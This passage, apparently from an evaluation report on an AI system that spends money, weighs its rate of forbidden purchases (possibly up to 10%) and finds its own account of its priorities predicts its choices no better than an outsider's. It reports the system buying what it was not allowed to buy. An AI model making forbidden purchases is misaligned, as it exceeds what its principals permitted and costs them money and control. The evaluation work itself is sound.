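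A manager deciding whether to let the system spend money unsupervised would look first at the forbidden purchases, whose true rate could be as high as 10%. The results don't support the claim that the system has self-knowledge, because its own account of its priorities predicts its choices about as well as an outsider's account does.

Averaging the rows requires deciding how many correct explanations make up for one forbidden purchase, and the test results don't show what that number should be. Anyone who needs a single number for a particular decision should choose the weights for that decision and publish them beside the full table.
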